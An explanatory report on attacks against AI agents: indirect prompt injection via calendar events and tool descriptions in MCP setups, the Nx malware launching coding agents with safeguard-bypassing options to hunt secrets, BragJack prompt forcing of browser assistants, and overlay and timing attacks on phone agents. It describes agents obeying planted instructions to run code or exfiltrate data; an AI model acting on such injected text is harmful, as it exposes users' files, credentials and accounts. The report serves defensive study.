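Users can extend a desktop assistant such as Claude Desktop by connecting tool servers, which are programs that offer functions such as reading a calendar or running commands. Most of these programs use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common connection format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Anthropic transferred governance of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July revision, puts downloads of MCP's main developer kits at close to half a billion a month.

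### How an assistant finds and calls a tool

In MCP, a server is any program that answers requests in the protocol's format, and it may run on the same laptop as the assistant. The assistant is the host, and it contains a client for each server, which handles the messages. With a local calendar server, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The host starts the server program and exchanges messages with it over stdio, the standard text channels that a program has for input and output. If the server is on another machine, the client sends web requests instead.
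2. The client asks for the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs that the tool accepts.
3. The harness adds these entries to the model's input.
4. The user asks what she has on tomorrow, and the model produces a call to the calendar tool with the date.
5. The client passes on the call. The server runs its own code, fetches the events and returns them as text.
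6. The harness adds that text to the model's input. The model then answers or calls another tool, possibly on a different server.

The server's developer can therefore put text into the model's input in step 3, and anyone who can add an event to her calendar can do so in step 6. The model also decides which tool to use and when, so Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, calls tools "model-controlled".

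Agents increasingly use these tools to change things as well as look them up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that act on outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of use.

### Ordinary code with the user's rights

A local server has the same ambient authority as any other program the user starts. Its list of tools describes what the model can request and doesn't restrict what the server itself can do. A server whose only tool reports the weather can also read the user's tax returns unless the operating system limits its access, as Windows has begun to do for connectors.

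In earlier versions of MCP, the host used a feature called Roots to specify which folders a server should work in. IntuitionLabs describes Roots as advisory, not as access control, so a hostile server could ignore it. The July 2026 revision deprecated Roots, but users lose little protection as a result.

Installing a server can also run code. The assistant starts the server with a command, and some assistants accept that command from a link the user clicks. A proposal on the Model Context Protocol site warns that these one-click installations could run embedded commands without the user seeing them.

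Desktop extensions make installation look more familiar. An extension for Claude Desktop is a zip archive containing a server's code and a manifest that describes its functions. A Chrome extension also has a manifest, but it declares permissions, such as access to certain websites, that the browser enforces. Chrome runs the extension's code in a sandbox, isolated from the user's files and the shell. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* draws this contrast and reports that Claude's extensions run without a sandbox and with "full system privileges".

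That phrase is imprecise, because a program normally runs with the rights of the user who starts it, not an administrator's, though the user's rights are enough to reach her data. A browser extension can also do harm despite its sandbox, as the tests of Claude for Chrome showed. But the user can see which permissions a browser extension wants before she installs it, and the browser limits it to those permissions.

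### A calendar entry that ran code

LayerX, a browser-security company, published its report on 9 February 2026. Its test used Claude Desktop with two connectors (connected tool servers), Google Calendar and Desktop Commander. Desktop Commander is an extension that can run any command on the computer.

The calendar contained an event titled "Task Management" with instructions to download code from a public repository and run its build file. The user asked Claude to check her latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the event, took the instructions to be the task she meant, and used Desktop Commander to carry them out. The downloaded code ran on her machine and, according to LayerX, no confirmation prompt appeared.

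Both connectors worked as designed, and someone reviewing them separately could reasonably have approved both. If only the calendar had been connected, a hostile event could have produced a misleading summary or perhaps changed the calendar. The event would never have reached the model if Desktop Commander had been the only connector. Connecting both multiplied the inputs and actions as described earlier, but here the actions included running any command.

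Other assistants and services have had similar problems. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* mentions that a month earlier, the security firm Miggo had described calendar invitations that leaked private data through Google's Gemini. Forkast reports a June 2026 claim by Tenet Security that attacks through connected services such as Sentry, which collects error reports from software, hijacked coding agents 85% of the time. That figure is second-hand and shouldn't carry much weight, but error reports are another plausible way for a stranger's text to reach an agent.

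### Whose fault was it?

LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. BeyondMachines notes that this score is the researchers' own and that the flaw has no CVE number. A 10 means the victim doesn't have to do anything, and LayerX calls the attack "zero-click". But the user had to install an extension that runs commands, connect her calendar and make a vague request. Under the current versions of CVSS, even visiting a web page counts as interaction and lowers the maximum score.

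LayerX also says that it used no adversarial prompt engineering. The event's text wasn't disguised, but it contained explicit instructions to download and run code, so this was a plain case of indirect prompt injection. LayerX calls the attack reliable but doesn't give a success rate or name the model. Its figures of 10,000 active users and 50 extensions are weak evidence of how many people had the dangerous combination, because the attack requires an extension that can execute code and LayerX names only one. The company also sold products in this area, and Akamai has since announced that it is acquiring it.

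LayerX and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* both report that Anthropic decided not to fix the problem. The best defence of that decision is that the attack falls outside the product's threat model, the set of attacks its maker undertakes to stop. The user chose both connectors, one of which exists to run commands, and no program exceeded its permissions. If this is a vulnerability in Claude Desktop, every coding agent with a shell and web access has the same one, and no small patch would remove it.

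This defence applies to the user and the developers she chose to trust, but not to the person who sent the invitation. She agreed that Claude could run commands for her, but she could not have learned from either extension that installing both gave strangers a route to her shell. Claude Desktop is the only program that handles both connectors, so it is the natural place for a check. If it showed no prompt, it also fell short of MCP's advice on consent, unless the testers had already given the tools standing permission. LayerX doesn't mention whether they had.

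So LayerX is right about the design, though it exaggerates the severity. Its remedy, which needs more work, is that calendar data should never reach a program that can run commands unless the user has explicitly consented, "at minimum once". But a developer who consented once so that her own reminder could start a backup would also have consented for a stranger's invitation. Asking every time would be safer only as long as she kept reading the prompts. A harness could ask only when somebody else wrote the event, but it would have to track who wrote each piece of text, much as SOPGuard tracks websites.

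### When the tool description is the attack

A malicious server can attack through the tool descriptions it supplies. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the assistant into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use.

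MCP allows a server's list of tools to change after installation, so reviewing a server before installing it can miss tools added later. According to the NSA, servers that users have already approved can often gain new abilities or data access without new approval.

The public MCP registry doesn't help much with detecting such changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected every entry in August 2026 (21,643 servers with 72,606 version records) and found that the registry does not version tool definitions. An assistant can't use it to check whether a description has changed since the user saw it. The assistant could keep its own copy and warn the user if the text changed, but this would not detect a server whose code started doing something else under the same description.

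A single connector can also give an attacker both access to private data and a way to publish it. The NSA reports that users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket access to act for them across private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private content into a public repository. Limiting permission to one repository would stop this, but separating connectors wouldn't.

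### The open port in MCP Inspector

Developers use MCP Inspector to test servers. Exploiting CVE-2025-49596, a 2025 flaw in the tool, required no mistake by a model. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes the tool's two parts, a web page where the developer works and a proxy that passes messages between that page and the server under test. The proxy listens on a port, a numbered entry point for network connections.

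One of the proxy's jobs is to start local servers, which means running commands. It accepted these commands without checking who had sent them. An attack would go like this:

1. The developer visits a hostile website while Inspector is running.
2. A script on the site sends a request to the proxy's port on the developer's own computer. It uses the address 0.0.0.0, which some browsers treat as the local machine.
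3. The proxy takes the request for a normal one and runs the command in it.

This is another case of cross-site request forgery, because the command runs even though the script can't read the proxy's reply. A server that uses only stdio avoids this particular problem because it opens no port for a website to contact. Inspector removed that protection by putting a proxy with an open port in front of the server.

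OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4. According to an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025), some copies of Inspector were reachable from the internet, so an attacker could use them without luring anyone to a website.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1 by adding authentication to the proxy, according to Zealynx's *CVE-2025-49596*. A request from an unrelated website is no longer enough to exploit it. The fix protects only people who have updated, and it doesn't change how browsers handle the address 0.0.0.0. Oligo Security raised that problem in 2024 and wrote in 2025 that major browsers still hadn't fixed it.

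OpenClaw's control panel had a related flaw in January 2026 because its developers also trusted connections from the same machine too much. Developers can fix such flaws by requiring authentication, but that would not have stopped the calendar attack, in which the user's own assistant made the request to run code.

### A scan of public servers

*Exposed by Design* (2026) measured how common flaws are among MCP servers on the public internet. The researchers searched eleven sources, including code repositories, package directories, certificate records and search engines for internet-connected devices. They made four measurement runs in July 2026 and confirmed 640 servers in production. They tested 414 of these while the servers were running, using a program built to check for ten classes of flaw.

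They found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including ways to read files outside the permitted folder and to inject database commands. If each vulnerability affected only one server, at most about a sixth of the tested servers had one. Across the confirmed servers, they also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls. Some of these tools may be meant to run code for anyone, but a server exposed by accident would let strangers run shell commands on the operator's machine.

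The researchers also found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. This may be less serious than it sounds. MCP makes authorisation optional, and a server that only publishes weather data has little need for it. Other servers may use a different kind of login. Between runs, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. The researchers took this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, but short-lived test servers could explain it equally well.

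The 640 confirmed servers are not a random sample, and they make up about 3% of the over 21,000 that the paper says are detectable online. More importantly for personal devices, a network scan can't find a server that an assistant starts over stdio. The results suggest how carefully some developers build MCP servers, but they don't give a rate for the servers on people's laptops.

### What the specification requires

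The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, leaves authorisation optional and recommends OAuth for servers that clients reach over the web. When a server uses OAuth, the client must specify which server it wants an access token for. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass them along. These rules address the confused deputy problem.

The July revision also tightened several checks, such as the one that verifies which login service sent a response. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) reviews six such refinements and finds that they apply established OAuth practice, with no new concepts, to a setting where one assistant may deal with many servers and login services.

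OAuth helps very little with a local server started over stdio. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, such a server should take its credentials from its environment instead. On a laptop, this often means environment variables, which a coding agent's commands could read in Li and colleagues' experiments. OAuth wouldn't restrict the server's access to local files even if the server used it.

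The revision no longer lets servers send requests to the client on their own initiative, an opening for attack that the NSA had criticised two months earlier. A server that needs something from the user must now request it in its response to a tool call. A malicious server can still request a password this way, and Akamai warns of phishing through AI interfaces that people trust.

The revision also removed sessions, which let a server remember earlier calls on the same connection. A server can instead return a handle, such as a code for a shopping basket, which the model includes in later calls. The Model Context Protocol text advises servers with authentication to treat a handle as "a name, not a capability" and check the caller's rights on each call. Without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use the basket. The handle is in the model's input, and an instruction planted there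 could lead the model to send the handle to another server.

The user-consent requirement in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is not formally binding. The protocol's overview says, in lower case, that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the same page explains that words such as "must" are binding only in capitals. The capitalised rule on the tools page is a SHOULD, a recommendation that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce" its security principles at the protocol level.

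The host therefore decides when to ask for approval, what to show and whether one approval covers later calls. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* finds that developers use a variety of approval mechanisms, so a call to the same server may trigger a prompt in one assistant and not in another. The specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call. This could have exposed the download in the calendar attack, but only if the user, who had just told Claude to take care of things, had stopped to read them.

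## Malicious software that uses the agents already installed

Malicious code already running on a device can start an installed agent, or send a message to one that is open, and give it instructions as the user would. The attacker doesn't have to hide those instructions in a web page or an e-mail. The model receives them as the user's request, so training it to distrust instructions in documents and tool output helps little.

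The attacker's gain from using an agent depends on what the malicious code can do without it. A program running under the user's account can already read the user's files, but a browser extension normally can't. The criminals who infected the Nx packages in August 2025 ran a program under the user's account, while the BragJack demonstrations, published in September 2026, started from a browser extension.

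### The compromised Nx packages

Nx is a tool that helps JavaScript developers build and test software. They download it from npm, a public registry of code packages. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) puts its downloads at about 4 million a week, and the Nx project claims about 6 million. An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as the installation finishes, with the privileges of whoever installed it.

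Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, the Nx project's own account, explains how the attackers gained the ability to publish. An automated check on GitHub handled the title of each proposed code change in an unsafe way, so that a shell would run any commands in it. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package* reports that this flaw was only five days old. The attack went as follows:

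1. The attackers proposed a change whose title contained shell commands, and the check ran them with the project's permissions.
2. The commands obtained a GitHub token that could write to the project. The attackers used it to add a malicious script and start the project's publishing process on it.
3. The publishing process had access to the project's npm token, and the script sent this token to the attackers.
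4. The attackers used the npm token to publish infected versions of Nx directly, without going through the project's normal release steps.

The Cline attack of January 2026 also began with a malicious title on GitHub, but it depended on an AI agent following the title's instructions. In the Nx attack, the title went directly to a shell, and agents became involved only once the infected packages reached developers' computers.

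Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, dates the first infected version to about 22:32 UTC on 26 August. He says the packages stayed available for just over five hours, while Strumpflohner says four. According to CyberInsider's *Supply chain attack hits Nx npm package with 4.6M weekly downloads*, GitHub began disabling the pages that held stolen data at 09:00 UTC the next day, so some victims' secrets could have been public for about ten hours.

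The malicious Nx package's installation script looked for Claude Code, Amazon Q and Gemini CLI on each computer. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* reports that the script started these tools with options that bypass their safeguards, such as Gemini's "yolo" option, and had them scan the disk for sensitive files. Always using the default mode did not protect developers, because the script started a new session and chose the mode itself.

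The script then used GitHub's command-line program, which many developers keep logged in, to upload what it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. That program was as much a confused deputy as the coding agents were, although it contains no language model.

### How often the agents complied

The only figures on how often the agents complied are second-hand. lf32's *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post, cites research by the security company Wiz, which found at least one AI command-line tool on about half of the compromised systems. Data theft through these tools succeeded less than 25% of the time, which the post attributes to the models rejecting suspicious requests. If that percentage refers to the computers with a tool installed, the agents helped the attackers on fewer than one in eight infected computers.

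This is a fairly good result for the models of 2025, since the request reached them as if the user had typed it. The attackers also tried to improve their chances by writing at least three versions of the prompt, the third of which named more specific files and excluded source code.

The result may not hold for a better prompt. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude nearly always sent the credentials file when that step looked like part of a routine task. The Nx prompt asked agents to search the disk for sensitive files, which is easier to recognise as theft. The models also differed, so it is unclear from these two results how much of the gap comes from the wording.

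Estimates of the damage are also rough. HackerNoobTips' *The s1ngularity supply chain attack* lists over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of cloud and npm credentials and about 20,000 files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports thousands of developer credentials, and Strumpflohner gives no total. These numbers cover the whole attack, including what the script took without an agent's help. kfchou's *s1ngularity* describes a second wave after the packages were gone, in which attackers used the leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

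Nx has since stopped using a long-lived npm token and now requires a person to approve each release. Strumpflohner also advises developers to keep fewer unprotected secrets on their computers, which would help against both an agent and an ordinary malicious script.

### BragJack

Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, showed that one browser extension could take over AI features in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes their shared design. The model runs on the vendor's servers, and a component in the browser carries out its commands. Depending on the product, this component can click, take screenshots or open files. It accepts commands only from a web page that the vendor controls, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome.

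An extension can't command the component directly, but many extensions can change web pages. Weizman's extension needed two common permissions, both of which ad blockers use. One let it alter pages, and the other, declarativeNetRequest, let it change the browser's network traffic. The extension used these permissions to put its own code into the vendor's page, and the component treated that code's commands as if they came from the vendor.

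Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* reports that in Chrome, the extension weakened the protections of the embedded Gemini page and replaced one of the page's scripts. The new script could make the browser open local files and take screenshots. It issued the commands that normally came from Gemini, so the attack did not require manipulating the model.

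Comet trusted several Perplexity addresses, including a test site that had weaker protection than the main site and normally redirected visitors to it. The extension blocked the redirect, added its code to the test page and used that page to send the agent a prompt. In the demonstration, Comet opened the test account's mailbox, summarised the last five e-mails and sent the summary to another address.

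Edge separates a "Think" mode from a "Do" mode, in which the agent can act. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) describes a timing flaw that let the malicious extension insert a prompt while the agent switched modes and then restore the agent's ability to act. In Claude in Chrome, the malicious extension got in through a marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel, according to the consultancy Ankura (2026). Ankura adds that Opera Neon's agent could act on websites, summarise e-mails and send data elsewhere.

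The table shows what Forever Security says it achieved on each product.

| Product | Directed the agent | Opened files on the computer | Took screenshots | Used the camera and microphone | Obtained the browsing history | Has a CVE number | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | $7,000 |
| Comet | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | $7,000 |
| Edge | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | $5,000 |
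| Opera Neon | yes | no | no | no | no | no | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | yes | no | no | no | no | no | $600 |

Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing" because the attacker gives the agent a complete prompt instead of planting text for it to find. Ankura says that the attack therefore never reaches the model's guardrails as untrusted content. That is true of defences that look for hostile text in web pages, but a model can still refuse a harmful request that seems to come from the user, as many did in the Nx attack.

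### How the vendors replied

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, in version 143.0.7499.192. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* reports that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had told Google about it in October. Weizman described it publicly in March. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July, in version 150.0.4078.48. The Chrome flaw had a severity rating of 8.8 out of 10, and the Edge flaw had a rating of 4.2.

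It is less clear whether the flaws in the other three products have been fixed. Ankura writes that the vendors have patched them, but The Hacker News notes that the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account. All three vendors paid a reward, which suggests that they accepted the reports as valid but doesn't show that their fixes work.

Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* attributes the unequal rewards to the nature of the flaws, since access to files or a camera is worth more than control of an agent. This fits the rewards for Chrome and Comet. But Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic, even though both attacks gave control of the agent and no access to files, so the companies' reward scales probably matter too.

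In May 2026 LayerX reported a similar problem in Claude in Chrome. Any extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude instructions and have it act for the attacker. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the issue and would fix it in the next version. Arghire reported in SecurityWeek that the fix stopped other extensions from issuing commands while Claude was in its standard mode, but that an attacker could switch it to a privileged mode without the user's approval or knowledge. LayerX had exaggerated its earlier finding about desktop extensions, but its complaint here, that Anthropic had added a check without removing the cause, is specific.

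An attacker can also falsify what an agent perceives. Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) describes a March demonstration against Claude Desktop in which an attacker who already controlled the computer invented browser tabs that only the agent could see and replaced real tool results with his own. A user who asked the agent for her bank balance could then get a false answer. BragJack was also a demonstration, and of these cases only the Nx attack is known to have harmed real users.

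### "The attacker's code could do that itself"

Malicious code that is already on a device may gain little from using an agent, and this was largely true of Nx. The installation script had all the user's privileges, and Kurmi lists SSH keys, npm tokens and environment secrets among the things the malware stole. A conventional search for such files would have worked on every infected computer, including those with no agent and those where the model refused.

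The Nx attackers gained a search that could adapt. A conventional program looks for the file names and patterns that its author thought of, whereas an agent can look through an unfamiliar folder and recognise that a file called "notes-old" contains a password. The attacker gets this ability by writing a few sentences of English, and the victim's subscription pays for the model. It is unknown whether the agent found much that the script would have missed, but its success rate was below 25%, so it can't have mattered on most computers.

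The objection is much weaker for BragJack, because the browser's sandbox normally keeps an extension away from the user's files and camera. ITPro explains that code in the Gemini panel could use capabilities the extension lacked, because the panel was a privileged part of the browser. The same Gemini page in an ordinary tab did not give an extension this access. The attacker therefore gained permissions that existed only because Google had built them into Chrome for its assistant.

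Edge, Opera Neon and Claude fall somewhere in between. An extension with permission to alter every website can already read the user's webmail when she opens it, and could send messages from her account. For such an extension, the agent mostly saves the attacker from writing separate code for Gmail, Outlook and every other site. But if an extension has access to only a few sites, the agent lets it reach all the others where the user is logged in. The attacker gained the most in the case LayerX reported, where the malicious extension needed no special permissions.

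The attacker has to get onto the device without the agent's help, but this is realistic. Microsoft investigated malicious extensions that posed as AI assistants and had reached about 900,000 installs, with activity at more than 20,000 organisations. The extensions collected chat histories and the addresses of pages that people visited. They stole this valuable data without hijacking any agent, so attackers with that kind of access may often not need BragJack's extra steps.

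### What security software can see

Endpoint security software monitors laptops and other devices for signs of an attack. It typically records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, and checks this activity for known malware and unusual behaviour. Attackers try to avoid notice by using trusted tools already installed on the device, a practice known as living off the land. Okta quotes a researcher, McCarty, who considers the use of coding agents a clear evolution of this practice.

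In the Nx attack, security software could have recorded npm starting a script, the script starting Claude Code, and GitHub's program uploading data. Developers use all these programs, and it is normal for a coding agent to read hundreds of files. The attack also turned off the agent's approval prompts, but this was weak evidence because many developers do the same. It was more suspicious that a package installation started a coding agent, since installing a package rarely requires one. Security software could block installations from doing this, though an attacker could respond by having the agent start later, from outside the installation.

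BragJack gives such software less to detect because everything happens inside the browser. No new program starts, and the only activity visible at the operating-system level is the browser opening a file or exchanging encrypted data with a website. The extension itself is still malicious code, and a reviewer or the browser could check for extensions that alter an AI vendor's pages. Clubic's second article, which cites The Hacker News, therefore overstates the problem when it says that the attacks use no malicious code and are invisible to traditional detection tools. Хакер says more cautiously that detection may be harder.

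It can be just as hard to work out afterwards who did what. Suppose an e-mail service's log shows that Alice's account opened five messages at 14:05 and sent a summary to an unfamiliar address. Alice may have done this herself or asked her agent to do it, or an extension may have given the agent the order. The service records the same login and browser in all three cases. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about Claude, which acts as the user within her session.

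Ankura recommends that companies record agents' activity separately from users'. Separate records would show whether Alice or her agent sent the summary, but on their own they wouldn't show who asked for it, because a forced prompt arrives through the same channel as her own requests. To show that, the log would also have to record which page or program submitted each prompt. Even this would have misled an investigator in the BragJack attacks, where the prompt came from a page that the vendor trusted but the extension had altered.

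Malware running under the user's account can change or delete the transcripts that a coding agent stores on the device. IANS reports that attackers could also erase evidence after hijacking Claude in Chrome. But most agents send each prompt to a model on the provider's servers, so the provider may hold a copy that the malware can't reach. A script that searches the disk without using an agent leaves no such copy, and neither does an agent that uses a local model.

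## Phone agents that operate other apps

A malicious program on a laptop often gains little from hijacking an agent, because it already has the user's rights. A malicious phone app has far fewer rights, so it has more to gain. Android runs each app under its own account in the kernel, so the mechanism that separates users' files on a shared computer also keeps a torch app out of the user's messages. Each app also carries its developer's cryptographic signature, which stops anyone else from updating it.

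Under these rules, an assistant could not order a taxi in one app and then text the arrival time to a friend from another, so it needs an exception. That exception can also give other apps more access. For example, a torch app that can mislead an agent with access to the user's messages indirectly gains that access.

### Three ways into another app

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, took apart nine phone agents and found that they work in broadly the same way. One of their examples is a request to remind John, over WeChat, of a meeting at 3 PM:

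1. The agent divides the request into steps and opens WeChat.
2. It reads the screen, either as an image or as a structured list of buttons and text.
3. The model chooses an action, such as tapping John's name. Some agents follow a fixed script here and use the model mainly to interpret the request.
4. The agent carries out the action and reads the screen again to check the result. It repeats this until it has sent the message.

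An agent with enough privilege can operate other apps using screenshots and injected touches. The model locates the "Send" button, for example, in a screenshot, and the operating system generates a tap at those coordinates. This works on almost any app without its developer's help. Agents that a phone's manufacturer builds in can inject touches directly, while research agents usually do it from a connected computer through Android's debugging tools.

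Agents that people install themselves usually operate other apps through accessibility services, which Android provides so that screen readers and similar aids can read another app's screen and press its buttons. The agent receives a tree of labelled elements instead of a picture, so it can find the right field more precisely. But the tree may contain text that the user can't see. *Not an A11y* (2026) includes an attack that hides its instruction in this text.

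The accessibility permission is also very broad. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents, in which this permission exposed everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chats, without notifying the user. Some of the phones switched the permission off after each task, but others switched it on to hail a ride and left it on.

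With the third method, an app's developer chooses which functions to offer. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains how this works on Android 16 and later. A note-taking app might declare a function for creating a note. Android indexes it, and an authorised assistant can look it up and call it with the right inputs, without having to open the app's screens. Apple's App Intents framework similarly lets developers declare actions that Siri and the Shortcuts app can run.

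Declared functions are the narrowest of the three exceptions, since an agent given only a function for creating notes can't delete them. But they don't separate trusted from untrusted text. In one of Google's examples, a user asks the agent to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's e-mail and add the ingredients to the user's shopping list. The agent calls the mail app's search function, reads the result and calls a function in the shopping app. An instruction planted in Lisa's e-mail could therefore lead the agent to call any other function available to it.

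### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built its Doubao assistant into the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. The phone went on sale on 1 December 2025 as a preview for developers and other professionals, at 3,499 yuan (about $495). Users could ask aloud for a booking or an order, and the assistant would move between apps to complete it.

Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that the phone gave ByteDance's assistant INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that manufacturers typically reserve for their own system components. Sun (2025) compares the permission to an invisible hand because it lets an assistant operate any app as a person would.

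The apps reacted within days. WeChat, China's dominant messaging and payment app, closed unexpectedly or logged people out. Its owner, Tencent, said it had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payment affiliate Alipay blocked the phone. According to Kenh14's *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*, banking apps told customers to turn Doubao off before transferring money.

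ByteDance responded quickly, confirming by 8 December that it was scaling back the assistant, according to Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025). Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) notes that the new limits covered finance, rewards and gaming.

A consumer version followed on 14 September 2026, and the NaviX Ultra phone that carries it went on sale two days later. Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* reports that the assistant still operates apps by simulating taps, though it now also uses supported tools, and that ByteDance labels this function a beta.

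ByteDance also published a protocol that lets developers refuse automation for a whole app, a page or a single action. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* reports that 151 apps had refused by mid-October, when a 30-day consultation ended. ByteDance says Doubao won't operate those apps but will gradually extend automation to others, which may include apps whose developers have never heard of the protocol. How well the list of refusals protects the apps on it depends on whether fixed code enforces it or the model is only instructed to follow it.

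Refusing the agent has not ended the problems. On 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was logging them out and showing warnings about their device. The Doubao team said its assistant had done nothing in Tencent's games, and the cause has not been confirmed.

### Security or competition?

Banks and payment apps look for fraud partly in how a customer uses the app, such as how she scrolls and where she pauses. The security case against the first Doubao phone is that its agent's injected taps, like a remote thief's, come from the customer's own phone and account but don't resemble her usual behaviour. Sacks reports that banks couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's.

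ByteDance answered that the assistant acted only with the user's explicit consent and paused at passwords and payments. These measures address the owner's consent, but they don't help a bank decide whether a transfer is genuine, and the other people in the owner's chats never agreed to let an agent read them.

Others saw the dispute as commercial. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". An app earns money from the time people spend in it, and an assistant that orders food or compares prices takes over the app's contact with its customers.

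The list of refusals supports both readings. Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou and Meituan account for 113 of the 151 apps, and the first three have their own AI products on the list. The chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. Payment fraud is an unlikely reason for that, though chatbots do hold private conversations. But the list also includes China Merchants Bank, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the three big telecoms operators, which compete with ByteDance much less directly.

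Some of the refusing companies work with other agents. StepFun, a Tencent-backed AI start-up, says its phone software is integrated with apps including Alipay and Meituan, according to City News Service's *Chinese Tech Firms Pitch AI Agents as the Future of Smartphones*. So these companies seem to object mainly to agents that operate their apps without an agreement. An agreement lets a company limit what the agent can do in its app and also protect its business, and the two motives are hard to separate.

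### What tests of phone agents found

Wu and colleagues tested five research frameworks, all using GPT-4o, and four unnamed commercial agents. They assumed that the attacker had an innocent-looking app on the phone, perhaps with permission to draw over other apps. For the attacks on what the agent reads and taps, the table lists an agent as vulnerable if at least one of ten attempts worked.

| Attack | Research frameworks | Commercial agents |
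|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in text on the screen | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Fake buttons | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Invisible window over a real button | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Pop-up just before the agent taps | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Fake app with a real app's package name | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Fake app that intercepts links to a real one | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

According to the paper's introduction, the invisible window and the pop-up defeated every agent, but in the detailed results each defeated seven of the nine agents.

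The commercial agents mostly resisted planted text, probably because several rely on fixed scripts. They were more vulnerable to old Android attacks. To save time, they open an app through a direct link that can contain details of the task, and a malicious app can register the same kind of link. In one test, a request for directions meant for a map app went to the attacker's app instead, along with the start and destination, which for a commuter would be home and work. The package-name attack is less realistic because the researchers first had to replace the real app with a fake one.

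An invisible window would also intercept a person's tap, but a person would probably notice that the wrong screen had opened, while a hijacked agent in the tests carried on. Wu and colleagues used such a window in a longer attack on Mobile-Agent-v2. When the user asked for a bank transfer, the window sent the agent's tap to a fake page, where text led the agent to fill in the bank password from its memory. The attack requires that the user has let the agent remember a bank password, which would be convenient but unwise.

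*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the delay between an agent reading the screen and tapping it. While the model is choosing an action, a different app can come to the front and receive the tap. The attack worked against each of the six agents tested on at least 10 of 15 tasks, and against Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun on all 15. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the attacking app could make the agent take photos or send text messages when Android's rules would have stopped the app from doing either itself without permission.

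Wu and colleagues modified Mobile-Agent-v2 to check the screen again immediately before each tap and to match the text on the screen more strictly against the user's request. Several attacks then succeeded less often, though attacks using planted text still worked some of the time.

Attackers also don't need an app of their own on the victim's phone to plant text. *MIRAGE* (2026) hid instructions in the kind of content that any user can post, and tested five agents on 1,111 samples. The attacks succeeded 23.0% to 30.2% of the time, depending on the agent. Success rates varied more by app. They were 30% or higher on Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, which fill the screen with users' posts and reviews, and lower on WhatsApp, Telegram, TikTok and Spotify.

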